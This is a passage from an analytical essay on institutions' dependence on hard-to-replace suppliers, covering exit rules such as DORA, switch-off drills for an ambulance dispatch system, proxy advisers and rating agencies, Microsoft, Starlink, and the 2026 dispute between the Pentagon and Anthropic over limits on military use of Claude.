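With the same equal split as before, a vendor with nothing to lose can extract about half of each figure. The agency can therefore reduce the vendor's leverage by negotiating longer notice or preparing a faster exit. The DGSI is fairly well protected by this measure, because its contract should run until about December 2028 and only the slowest transition in the official estimate would continue past that date. But the contract is little help if the supplier goes bankrupt or its government orders it to stop.

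### Rules meant to keep exit possible

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is meant to improve both sides of this calculation for banks and other financial firms. Since January 2025, a firm that buys technology for a critical or important function has had to keep a documented and tested exit plan. Its contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. Meeting these requirements takes staff time, testing and harder negotiations, which will presumably burden small firms most.

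DORA is too recent to have a record of exits that went well because of it, but one weakness is already visible: hundreds of banks may have named the same cloud provider as their fallback. Each bank's plan could pass its own test, yet all of them could fail together if a large provider stopped, because the others wouldn't have enough spare capacity. This is a serious possibility because three cloud companies serve most of the industry.

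European supervisors also oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none whose main business is making AI models. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. This may make failures rarer, but it doesn't give a bank an alternative to its supplier. Customers may even be more likely to let their fallbacks decay if a supplier is very reliable.

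Britain's regime for critical third parties puts more of the burden on suppliers. Once the Treasury designates a company, the company must test how it would cope with severe disruption and plan for ending a service in an orderly way, including transferring it to someone else. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies, so the rules did not yet apply to any supplier.

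In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to guard against dependence on one vendor when they buy AI. It said contracts should cover the transfer of knowledge, the portability of data and models, and clear pricing. Separate procurement rules make agencies justify any purchase made without competition and state what they will do to make competition possible next time. In its justification, the naval command publicly admitted the risk and promised to package its software in open formats that run on any cloud, but it still signed with Microsoft for three years. The main test of the requirement to plan for competition will be whether the command has more choice in 2028.

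Exit terms seem to help less when they are added late. In 2021 the Post Office added them to its 22-year-old contract with Fujitsu, including access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property and help in handing over to a new supplier. The terms may have made the handover to Accenture possible, but five years later the Post Office was still paying for contract extensions.

### Portable data and second suppliers

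Data portability lets a customer take its records to a competitor. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch with at most two months' notice. As adopted, it also bans switching charges from January 2027. Providers bear most of the cost because they have to build export tools and lose the switching fees, though they may recover some of it through higher prices.

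Portability would secure the ambulance agency's six years of call records and probably the corrections that staff entered about flooded bridges. It would not necessarily cover what the vendor's model had learned from them, and dispatchers would still need retraining. Data transfer was only one of several obstacles that the Post Office listed, and export fees were not the reason the naval command stayed with Microsoft. Portability removes an obstacle that a supplier can easily create on purpose, but not those that build up unintentionally.

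A second supplier gives more protection if the institution uses it. The naval command's contract came under a Pentagon programme that already included Amazon, Google and Oracle, so it nominally had three alternatives. None could take over the work, because none had been doing any of it. The ambulance agency would likewise gain little from signing a reserve contract and leaving it unused. If it used a rival vendor in two provinces, the vendor would learn the roads and the hospitals' practices, and dispatchers there would discover the faults in its system.

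Splitting calls between two vendors requires a second lease and a second set of connections to every hospital. It also reduces performance somewhat, since neither vendor sees all the calls. France made a similar investment when it partnered with ChapsVision, four years before the government announced the switch from Palantir. The evidence so far is that the partnership made leaving politically possible, but it will not be clear whether it also made leaving technically possible until the DGSI turns Palantir's software off.

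### Drills with the system switched off

A timed drill measures how well an institution works without the system, while plans and contracts only describe what it expects to happen. The agency could switch the system off in one region during randomly chosen shifts and compare response times with those on ordinary shifts. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials in medicine, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in a random order. A dispatch drill could follow the same design.

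A drill can detect severe dependence with surprisingly few calls. Suppose response times have a standard deviation of ten minutes, and the agency wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For each of the two conditions, it needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / *d*²

calls, where *d* is the difference in minutes. For a difference of eleven minutes, this comes to about 13 calls with the system and 13 without. For one minute, it comes to nearly 1,600 of each. Calls in the same shift share the same weather and staff, so the agency would have to spread the drill over several shifts. Even so, an institution that is dangerously dependent could find out in a week.

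The main drawback of such a drill is that some patients wait longer. The agency could limit this by starting with a quiet hour and leaving the system running in the background for a supervisor to use on the most urgent calls. But keeping the system available will make staff seem better able to work without it than they are, and so will announcing the drill a month ahead and staffing it with the best people. A fair test would have to include an unannounced night shift and eventually a shift during a storm. It would also have to last longer than a few hours, because fatigue and backlogs take time to build.

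Drills should also help to preserve the skill they measure, though none of the medical or aviation evidence compares institutions that hold drills with institutions that don't. Drills can't replace staff who have left. If a service needs 40 dispatchers and only ten remain, drills will improve the skills of those ten and make the shortage more obvious.

Switching the system off measures only how well the fallback works. To learn how long changing vendors would take, the agency would also have to move one province to another vendor and time the move. With both results, it could estimate what the vendor could demand. If crews in the drill took ten minutes, or the province changed vendors in a month, the vendor would have little leverage, whatever its contract allowed. If crews took nineteen minutes and the move took three years, the vendor would have considerable leverage, although it might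 still have reasons not to use it.

People who think that nobody ends up in control would want a drill in which several institutions switch off their AI at once. An agency that switched off alone might pass because every hospital's AI was still producing bed lists for its dispatchers. If the hospitals switched theirs off on the same night, the dispatchers would have to phone wards where nobody knew how many beds were free. No single institution can order such a test, and the one that most needs the result may not be able to persuade the others to take part.

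## Whether hard-to-replace advisers and suppliers have got their way

The ambulance agency can use a drill to learn how much its vendor could demand, but not whether the vendor would get it. Supporters and critics of the controller view disagree about whether it would, and vendors of AI decision systems have rarely tested this in public. There is more evidence from older relationships, such as those between investment funds and their voting advisers, financial regulators and credit rating agencies, and armies and the companies that provide their communications.

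### How many votes an adviser can move

An investment fund may own shares in thousands of companies and can vote at every annual meeting. Few funds have the staff to study all those ballots, so many buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) reports that two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90 per cent of the American market.

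Funds usually vote as ISS recommends, but they might have voted the same way without its advice. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, Malenko and Shen (2018) described how they separated the effect of ISS's advice from funds' own views. They studied shareholders' advisory votes on executive pay in 2010 and 2011, when ISS looked closely at a company's pay only if its one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below the median for its industry. Companies just below that cut-off were much like those just above it, except that ISS was more likely to oppose their pay.

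Their graphs give a rough version of the result. Just below the cut-off, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to get a negative recommendation, and their average support was about 5 points lower. If the additional negative recommendations caused the whole drop, each of them cost

5 / 0.20 = 25 percentage points

of support. The formal estimate is also about 25 points. It rests on only 403 votes near the cut-off, so it is imprecise, but it is statistically significant. In 2012, after ISS had abandoned the rule, support no longer dropped at the cut-off. Investors had apparently been reacting to ISS, since they showed no interest in the median itself.

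ISS influenced many votes but changed far fewer results. It opposed 256 of the 2,020 pay proposals in the full sample, and 227 of those still passed. An adviser whose opposition reduces support by 25 percentage points can defeat only proposals that would otherwise get between 50 and 75 per cent of the vote, and most pay proposals would get more than 90 per cent without its opposition.

The effect was stronger at companies whose shares were spread among many small or short-term investors, who have little reason to do their own research. Large fund managers are more independent. Lux and colleagues report that ISS backed more than 70 per cent of shareholder proposals in the 2016 and 2017 seasons, while four of the largest managers backed between 14 and 33 per cent. But Shu (2020) estimated in *Proxy Advice Industry and Its Growing Influence* that the share of ISS's customers who follow it blindly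 rose from 12 per cent in 2006 to 23 per cent in 2017. This is roughly what Emerson's theory of dependence predicts, because the funds that defer most are those with the fewest alternatives.

### From votes to pay policy

Pay votes don't bind a company, but directors take them seriously. Malenko and Shen cite research in which about 80 per cent of British companies that met more than 20 per cent opposition removed the disputed pay practices. If less than 70 per cent of votes support a company's pay and the company doesn't respond adequately, ISS may recommend voting against the directors on its pay committee, or even the whole board. *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement* found that companies whose vote results lead ISS to review their dealings with shareholders start talking to shareholders much more, and keep doing so. The shareholders seem to value this, so this kind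 of influence isn't necessarily harmful.

Voting records probably understate ISS's influence over policy. If a board redesigns its bonus scheme in the autumn to follow the ISS guidelines, it will get a positive recommendation in the spring, and the vote will look like an ordinary approval.

ISS also sells consulting to the companies it judges. Lux and colleagues report a complaint by the chip-equipment maker Axcelis that ISS opposed its share plan shortly before the annual meeting and then offered to help it model alternatives. The electronics company Garmin complained that ISS gave it a poor assessment with little explanation and suggested that proper guidance would require a substantial fee. These are the companies' own accounts, but a 2016 study by the economist Tao Li provides stronger evidence. After Glass Lewis, which has no consulting arm, began to cover a company, ISS toughened its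 stance more if the company was probably one of its own consulting clients. This suggests that ISS had been lenient with clients before, although Li had to guess from companies' size which ones were clients.

If Li is right, the companies paid because the funds depended on the adviser. The ambulance vendor could similarly sell hospitals advice on how to rank higher when its system assigns patients. The vendor might never demand anything from the agency, and the earlier bargaining formula would leave out the vendor's gain because it counts only what the vendor can extract from the agency.

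### Replacing the advisers with AI

Regulation helped make proxy advisers hard to give up. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, the head of the SEC division that oversees fund managers admitted that the regulator's past actions may have led managers to treat advisers as "a de facto regulatory safe harbor". Managers came to believe they had to vote every share, and buying recommendations was a cheap way to show they had taken care. Many then made the adviser's recommendation their default vote. They could override it, but the official remarked that everyone knows how much effort that takes.

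The advisers' influence also made them enemies, including Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, and President Trump, who ordered a review of the industry in December 2025. The following month JPMorgan's asset management arm replaced its proxy advisers in the United States with Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings (Saini, 2026, *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*). Wells Fargo's wealth management arm also stopped using proxy advisers within weeks. Its new system runs on a platform from Broadridge, a financial technology company, according to Banking Dive, so the bank still relies on an outside firm, but now to process its votes.

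Government pressure continued through the year. In August the Justice Department, citing concern about concentration, withdrew a 1987 letter saying it did not intend to challenge ISS, though it did not accuse ISS of breaking the law (Morrison Foerster, *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny*, 2026). In December the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirmed that managers and their index-fund clients may agree not to vote at all. Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing a single house recommendation in 2027. In September it merged with the data company Clarity AI (Dina, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*, 2026).

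AI can already copy much of what the advisers do. Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, gave a model ISS's guidelines, and it matched ISS on 75 per cent of shareholder proposals. Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, found that voting as their own AI recommended led to higher returns, and that adding the advisers' recommendations didn't improve the AI's guidance. ISS may therefore have owed its position less to rare skill than to low prices, habit and legal cover.

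It is unclear whether ISS has lost influence. *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (Jones, Vanbastelaer and Grantz, 2026) compared support for pay proposals that an adviser backed with support for those it opposed. Among companies in the S&P 500 index, the gap shrank from 29.9 points in 2021 to 22.6 in 2026. But *Staying Alive* (Carter, Carlock and colleagues, 2026) found that ISS's gap for the same index widened from 26 points to 28 in the latest year. Both teams work for firms that advise companies. Their samples also differ, because Jones and colleagues published before the season had ended.

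The figures from Carter and colleagues suggest a problem with the measure itself.

| Type of vote | How often ISS opposed management, 2025 to 2026 | Gap in support, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | 9.2% to 8.3% | 26 to 28 points |
| Social proposals from shareholders | 15% to 13% | 18 to 24 points |
| Governance proposals from shareholders | 55% to 66% | 35 to 23 points |
| Unopposed directors | 2.5% to 3% | 13.3 to 12.6 points |

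The gap grew where ISS opposed management less often and shrank where it did so more often. If ISS drops its borderline objections, the remaining ones concern proposals that investors would have disliked anyway, so the gap can widen even if nobody pays more attention to ISS. Malenko and Shen avoided this problem with the cut-off, but ISS no longer uses it. ISS's influence over pay has probably declined somewhat since 2021, as Jones and colleagues think, but it seems unlikely to have collapsed.

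ISS can move a quarter of the votes, but it also seems to have adjusted its own advice to what the government would tolerate. It backed 46 per cent of social proposals in 2024 and only 13 per cent in 2026, a fall that Carter and colleagues link to the political climate.

Replacing the advisers may only shift their influence elsewhere. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, written for companies facing shareholder campaigns, warns that language models have ingrained tendencies that can sway votes. If hundreds of funds moved from ISS to the same model, the model's developer could gain the influence that ISS lost.

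### Credit ratings written into law

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue more than 90 per cent of the ratings in the United States. Since the 1930s, regulators have used ratings in their rules, first to limit which bonds banks could buy and from 1975 to set how much capital brokers needed. The Basel II accord of 2004 spread the practice to banks in many countries. Under its standard method, a bank had to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of a loan's weighted value, and the weight was 20 per cent for a company rated AA but 100 per cent for one rated BBB. On a loan of $100 million, a downgrade from AA to BBB raised the required capital from $1.6 million to $8 million.

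The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that credit rating agencies were really selling "regulatory licenses", meaning access to the better regulatory treatment that came with a good rating. Borrowers would need one even if the rating told investors nothing new. The official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Partnoy's argument would explain why the same three agencies still dominate the market.

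The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal regulators to replace credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. It also ended an exemption, so that rating agencies could be liable as experts if a prospectus quoted their ratings. The rating agencies then refused to let issuers quote them. But an SEC rule required the prospectuses of many asset-backed bonds, which repackage loans such as car finance, to disclose ratings. Issuers could not lawfully sell those bonds to the public without the rating agencies' consent.

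The day after the act became law, SEC staff told Ford's lending arm that it could leave ratings out of its prospectuses for six months, and in November they extended the concession indefinitely. By withholding consent, the agencies avoided the liability that Congress had just imposed. This is good evidence for the controller view, since a government with full legal authority over three domestic suppliers yielded to them within a day. However, the SEC was in a weak position largely because of its own disclosure rule, and it restarted the market by waiving that rule.

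Removing ratings from federal rules took much longer. Bank regulators had replaced them in their capital rules by 2013, and the SEC removed them from its rules for money-market funds in 2015 and from a rule on securities offerings in 2023. The act didn't cover state insurance regulation or the private contracts that tell fund managers which bonds they may hold. In the 2020 emergency, the Federal Reserve used the major agencies' ratings to decide which companies' bonds it could buy. Congress mostly succeeded in removing ratings from federal rules, but it did much less to reduce investors' and officials' reliance on them.

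Credit rating agencies' opinions carry less weight where investors can judge a borrower for themselves. When S&P downgraded the United States in August 2011, investors bought more US government bonds, and the government's borrowing costs fell.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Advisers influence institutions through their recommendations, whereas a cloud provider can stop providing a service. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, commissioned a review and in September disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

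Microsoft made this decision without a government order, but under pressure from journalists and protesting employees. According to the *Guardian*, the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said that the army's operations would not suffer.

Microsoft said that its review supported parts of the reporting and that it had not looked at the customer's data. The parties still dispute how the army used the recordings and how much Microsoft's executives knew when the project began. Microsoft enforced its own terms by stopping one customer from using its servers in this way, but it did not change the customer's policy, and there is no public evidence that the surveillance ended.

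### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

The court's case also involved pressure from a government. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's investigation of Israel. Khan later lost access to his Microsoft email account and switched to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denies suspending its services to the court, but has acknowledged that the two were in contact during the process that led to a sanctioned official being disconnected. It is unclear from the public record whether Microsoft or the court took the final step in disconnecting him.

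The prosecutor could replace an email account in a day, but replacing the court's office software would take longer. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would move to openDesk, a package of open-source programs from a German state-owned company. The court has about 1,800 workstations to convert. Microsoft had already promised European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, but it could lose such a challenge.

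The United States wanted the court to withdraw its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Its sanctions disrupted the prosecutor's work, but the court did not withdraw the warrant.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine depended on its supplier far more heavily. It began using Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and its army came to rely on the service to fly drones and direct artillery. That September, Ukrainian forces sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection and the attack failed.

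Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected the account. In either version, the head of a private company decided whether a military operation could go ahead. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage during Ukraine's counter-offensive in the Kherson region, leaving troops without communications. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

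The Ukrainians could do little about SpaceX's refusal that night, but they attacked Sevastopol with sea drones again the next month. The refusal affected one operation but did not change Ukraine's strategy.

SpaceX's hold over Ukraine may have been more useful to the US government than to SpaceX. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a deal on its minerals. Musk denied the report. Ukraine signed a revised agreement in April, but Washington had also suspended military aid and intelligence sharing in March, so nobody can say how much the reported Starlink threat contributed. Poland pays for many of Ukraine's terminals, so Ukraine had an ally with a Starlink contract, but that did not give it a second network.

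Finding a substitute for Starlink has been slow. In April 2025 the French company Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine, compared with Starlink's total of about 50,000. The European Union is building its own satellite network but does not expect it to be ready until around 2030.

### What carries over to AI decision systems

Advisers' influence over single decisions probably carries over best to AI systems. ISS moved a quarter of the votes even though funds had days to read its advice, could compare it with that of Glass Lewis, and were only some of the voters. An ambulance dispatcher has seconds to decide, usually sees one recommendation, and decides alone. Whoever sets the ambulance system's objectives should therefore have more influence over each dispatch than ISS had over each vote.

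Influence over policy is harder to transfer, because ISS and the rating agencies gained it partly by making their criteria known. Boards could design their pay to suit ISS because ISS publishes its guidelines. If the ambulance vendor published how its system ranks hospitals, the hospitals would adapt to the ranking. But publication also makes an adviser easier to replace, as Lee and Souther showed by giving ISS's guidelines to a model. A vendor that keeps its criteria secret is harder to copy, but outsiders can't easily adapt to criteria they don't know. The vendor could avoid this trade-off if a regulator accepted using its system as proof of good practice. Institutions would then stay with it for legal safety even if a rival were just as good, much as fund managers stayed with ISS.

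A vendor that runs the system on its own servers can also punish its customers. But punishing a customer, or openly threatening to, gives that customer and everyone watching a reason to look for alternatives. Suppose the ambulance contract earns the vendor 20 units a year, and the vendor threatens to withdraw the system to get a single concession worth 30. The vendor loses overall if the threat makes the agency leave more than eighteen months sooner than it otherwise would have. A vendor that expects to keep the contract for ten years therefore has good reason never to make the threat.

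This restraint weakens when a supplier takes longer to replace. Unit 8200 could move its data within days, so Microsoft had little to gain from threatening it. Ukraine would have needed years to replace Starlink, and a supplier in that position could make several demands before its customer could switch. A government that controls the supplier may show even less restraint, since the supplier bears the loss when customers leave.

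Public cases probably give a distorted picture of how often suppliers get their way. Refusals and shutdowns make news, whereas an official who quietly drops an inspection rule leaves little trace. But journalists and critics look for scandals involving Microsoft and Musk, and pay less attention to the thousands of suppliers that renew contracts on ordinary terms. A fairer count would start from a list of contracts with suppliers that customers could not quickly replace. It would then record every request the supplier made outside the contract and whether the customer agreed.

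## The US government and Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on the military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and two days later the United States went to war with Iran, still using Claude. The dispute became public in unusual detail, and it is probably the closest thing yet to a real test of an AI vendor's leverage against a state. It is an unusual test because the Pentagon, not Anthropic, wanted to change the existing terms.

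### The demand and the refusal

The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. The Pentagon also had other AI suppliers. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

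Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, describes what happened next. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept that term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

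The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), Hegseth wrote that Big Tech would never hold American soldiers "hostage" and gave Anthropic six months to hand its work to another provider. He made the designation formal on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

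### What each side argued

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that both limits had large grey areas, that the military could not negotiate each use with a company, and that Claude might unexpectedly block something. Toh and Mullins report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for commanders.

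Anthropic argued that "lawful" is too weak a limit for surveillance because the law does not take account of AI. The Pentagon can already collect Americans' social media posts and concealed-carry permit records, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). An AI system could build profiles by combining millions of these posts and records, far more than an analyst could read. The company also said it remained committed to national security work and pointed to its early start on classified networks.

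The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have restricted it little at the time, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them. Anthropic wanted control at the level of policy, ruling out two kinds of use altogether, and did not ask to approve individual strikes.

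Anthropic and the government also disagreed about the punishment. Anthropic's lawyer said that a government that distrusts a model can stop buying it, and the government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Yet the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, which Anthropic called a contradiction. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic but could not yet do without Claude.

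### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had acted under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law | A 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains |
| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: the judges leave the designation in force |
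| Main decision | 27 August: the judge sets the designation aside | 25 September: two of three judges uphold the designation |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech about AI safety, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). In Washington, the appeals court majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and read the 2018 law as aimed at hostile states and saboteurs rather than at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

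The appeals court's early ruling shows how much the war helped the government. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court management of the military's AI supply during a conflict. They also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery. The answer affects Anthropic's leverage, because a vendor that can't reach a delivered model can't change it or switch it off.

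At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority focused on the technology. One called Claude unpredictable and the other called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But OpenAI's and Google's models are also hard to predict, so switching vendors does not remove this risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Morse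 points out that the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even if Anthropic wins in court, it may not get its old position back. The Pentagon has been moving its work to other models during the litigation, and a judgment that lets Anthropic compete for contracts would not require anyone to move that work back.

### How hard it was to replace Claude

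In March many people in and around the Pentagon expected the move away from Claude to be slow. Staff and contractors told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives. One official said that some colleagues were searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a job they had given to Claude before. Developers stood to lose the AI agents they had built, and some were deliberately delaying the move. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months.

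The hardest part of replacing Anthropic's model appeared to be Maven, Palantir's targeting platform. Its developers had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of its prompts and workflows, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as connect another model.

Others left quickly. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that an investor in ten young defence companies said within days that the companies had stopped using Claude for military work and were replacing it. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven. Neither statement indicates how much those organisations had relied on Claude.

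On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. According to Vincent, he said that Maven had moved "months ago", that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model, and that they found xAI's Grok far faster than both. By a simple count of days, the 180-day limit had expired on 2 September, so about a tenth of the work was late.

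A month later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Toh and Mullins, however, wrote on 26 October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and that the military was reportedly still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the reports of difficulty they link to are from 7 and 19 March, so those reports don't contradict what Michael and Sankar said in the autumn.

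| Who | When | Account of the replacement | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors, quoted by Reuters | March | Slow, costly and unpopular | Some had built their own tools with Claude, and contractors would have to redo work |
| Michael | September | Nearly complete, and users prefer the new models | The Pentagon ordered the change and was defending it in court |
| Sankar | October | Complete, with no operational impact | Palantir sells software that lets customers switch models |
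| Toh and Mullins | October | Adequacy unclear | They want the government to rely less on technology companies |

The Pentagon has probably replaced Claude in its classified systems, since Michael gave specific figures and the accounts of serious difficulty are from the spring. The claim that the switch had no operational impact is much harder to believe. If staff went back to Excel even for a few weeks, the switch disrupted their work, and rebuilding parts of Maven took Palantir's engineers away from other work.

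It is also unclear whether the new models are as good as Claude. Nobody has published a comparison in which military users did the same tasks with both. Users who prefer the newer ChatGPT may be comparing it with a version of Claude that was several months old when they gave it up. If so, their preference would reflect the pace of progress more than any difference between the two companies. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But the official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which does not let users build agents or connect it to their email, and those limits would apply whichever company's model it ran.

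The timetable favoured the Pentagon because the Pentagon had set it. The removal order came on 6 March. If the last work moved at the end of September, the replacement took about 208 days, four weeks longer than the 180 days allowed. If it had taken the 12 to 18 months that Saunders mentioned, the military would have had to extend the deadline or manage without Claude for six months to a year. The fictional ambulance agency could not have set itself a similar timetable, because it could not order a foreign vendor it had just banned to keep working for another six months.

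### New terms for the other companies

Toh and Mullins write that the Pentagon's agreements with other AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Sankar says the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which it can keep running even if their makers change their minds.

In June a presidential memo also required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on, Constantin reports. If vendors comply, the military has less reason to fear that one will suspend a model in the middle of an operation.

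The rule has a drawback for the military as well. If a vendor discovers that an update has made its model misread satellite images taken at dusk, it needs permission before it repairs the fault. The rule also gives officials no way to know whether a vendor has trained its next model to refuse certain requests, so they would have to test for that before accepting the model.

These powers depend on whether the vendor is within the government's reach and on what the law covers. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European company that refused such a use would have to rely on its contract and would have no designation to challenge in court.

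### The export order of 12 June

In the same month, the government cut off other people's access to Anthropic's models. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, and the department restored access on 1 July. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but it led Anthropic to disable the models for every customer. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access, and Constantin reports that developers in India lost it overnight.

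The Commerce Department's power came from its legal authority over Anthropic, which could switch the models off by itself. The department did not own the models or run the servers, and most of the people who lost access had no dealings with it. A customer in Delhi who had chosen Anthropic carefully, negotiated a long notice period and paid every bill would still have lost access that night.

Anthropic bore most of the commercial cost of the order, although such an order may also damage the reputation of the issuing country's technology industry. To protect themselves against another US order, foreign customers would need a model from another country or one they can run themselves. A second American vendor would protect them only if the problem were a dispute with Anthropic.

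The suspension lasted 19 days and covered two models, so customers could presumably use an older Anthropic model or a rival's in the meantime. The disruption depended on how closely they had built their work around the suspended models. We cannot tell from this episode what foreign customers or their governments would have conceded to get the models back.

### How the three views fare

If power goes to whoever controls the system, the Pentagon would probably have yielded to Anthropic, but it did not. Anthropic lost its military contracts, and its two limits did not become general policy. Supporters of this view can reply that the military had accepted the limits while it had no reason or opportunity to change vendor. The Pentagon also kept using Claude in a war for months after ordering its removal, which suggests that it could not easily do without the system.

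The bargaining formula explains most of the result. Rival companies already had contracts, so the Pentagon had a much better alternative than going back to manual work. The government could also make Anthropic lose far more than one contract. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose business worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, while its 2025 contract was capped at $200 million.

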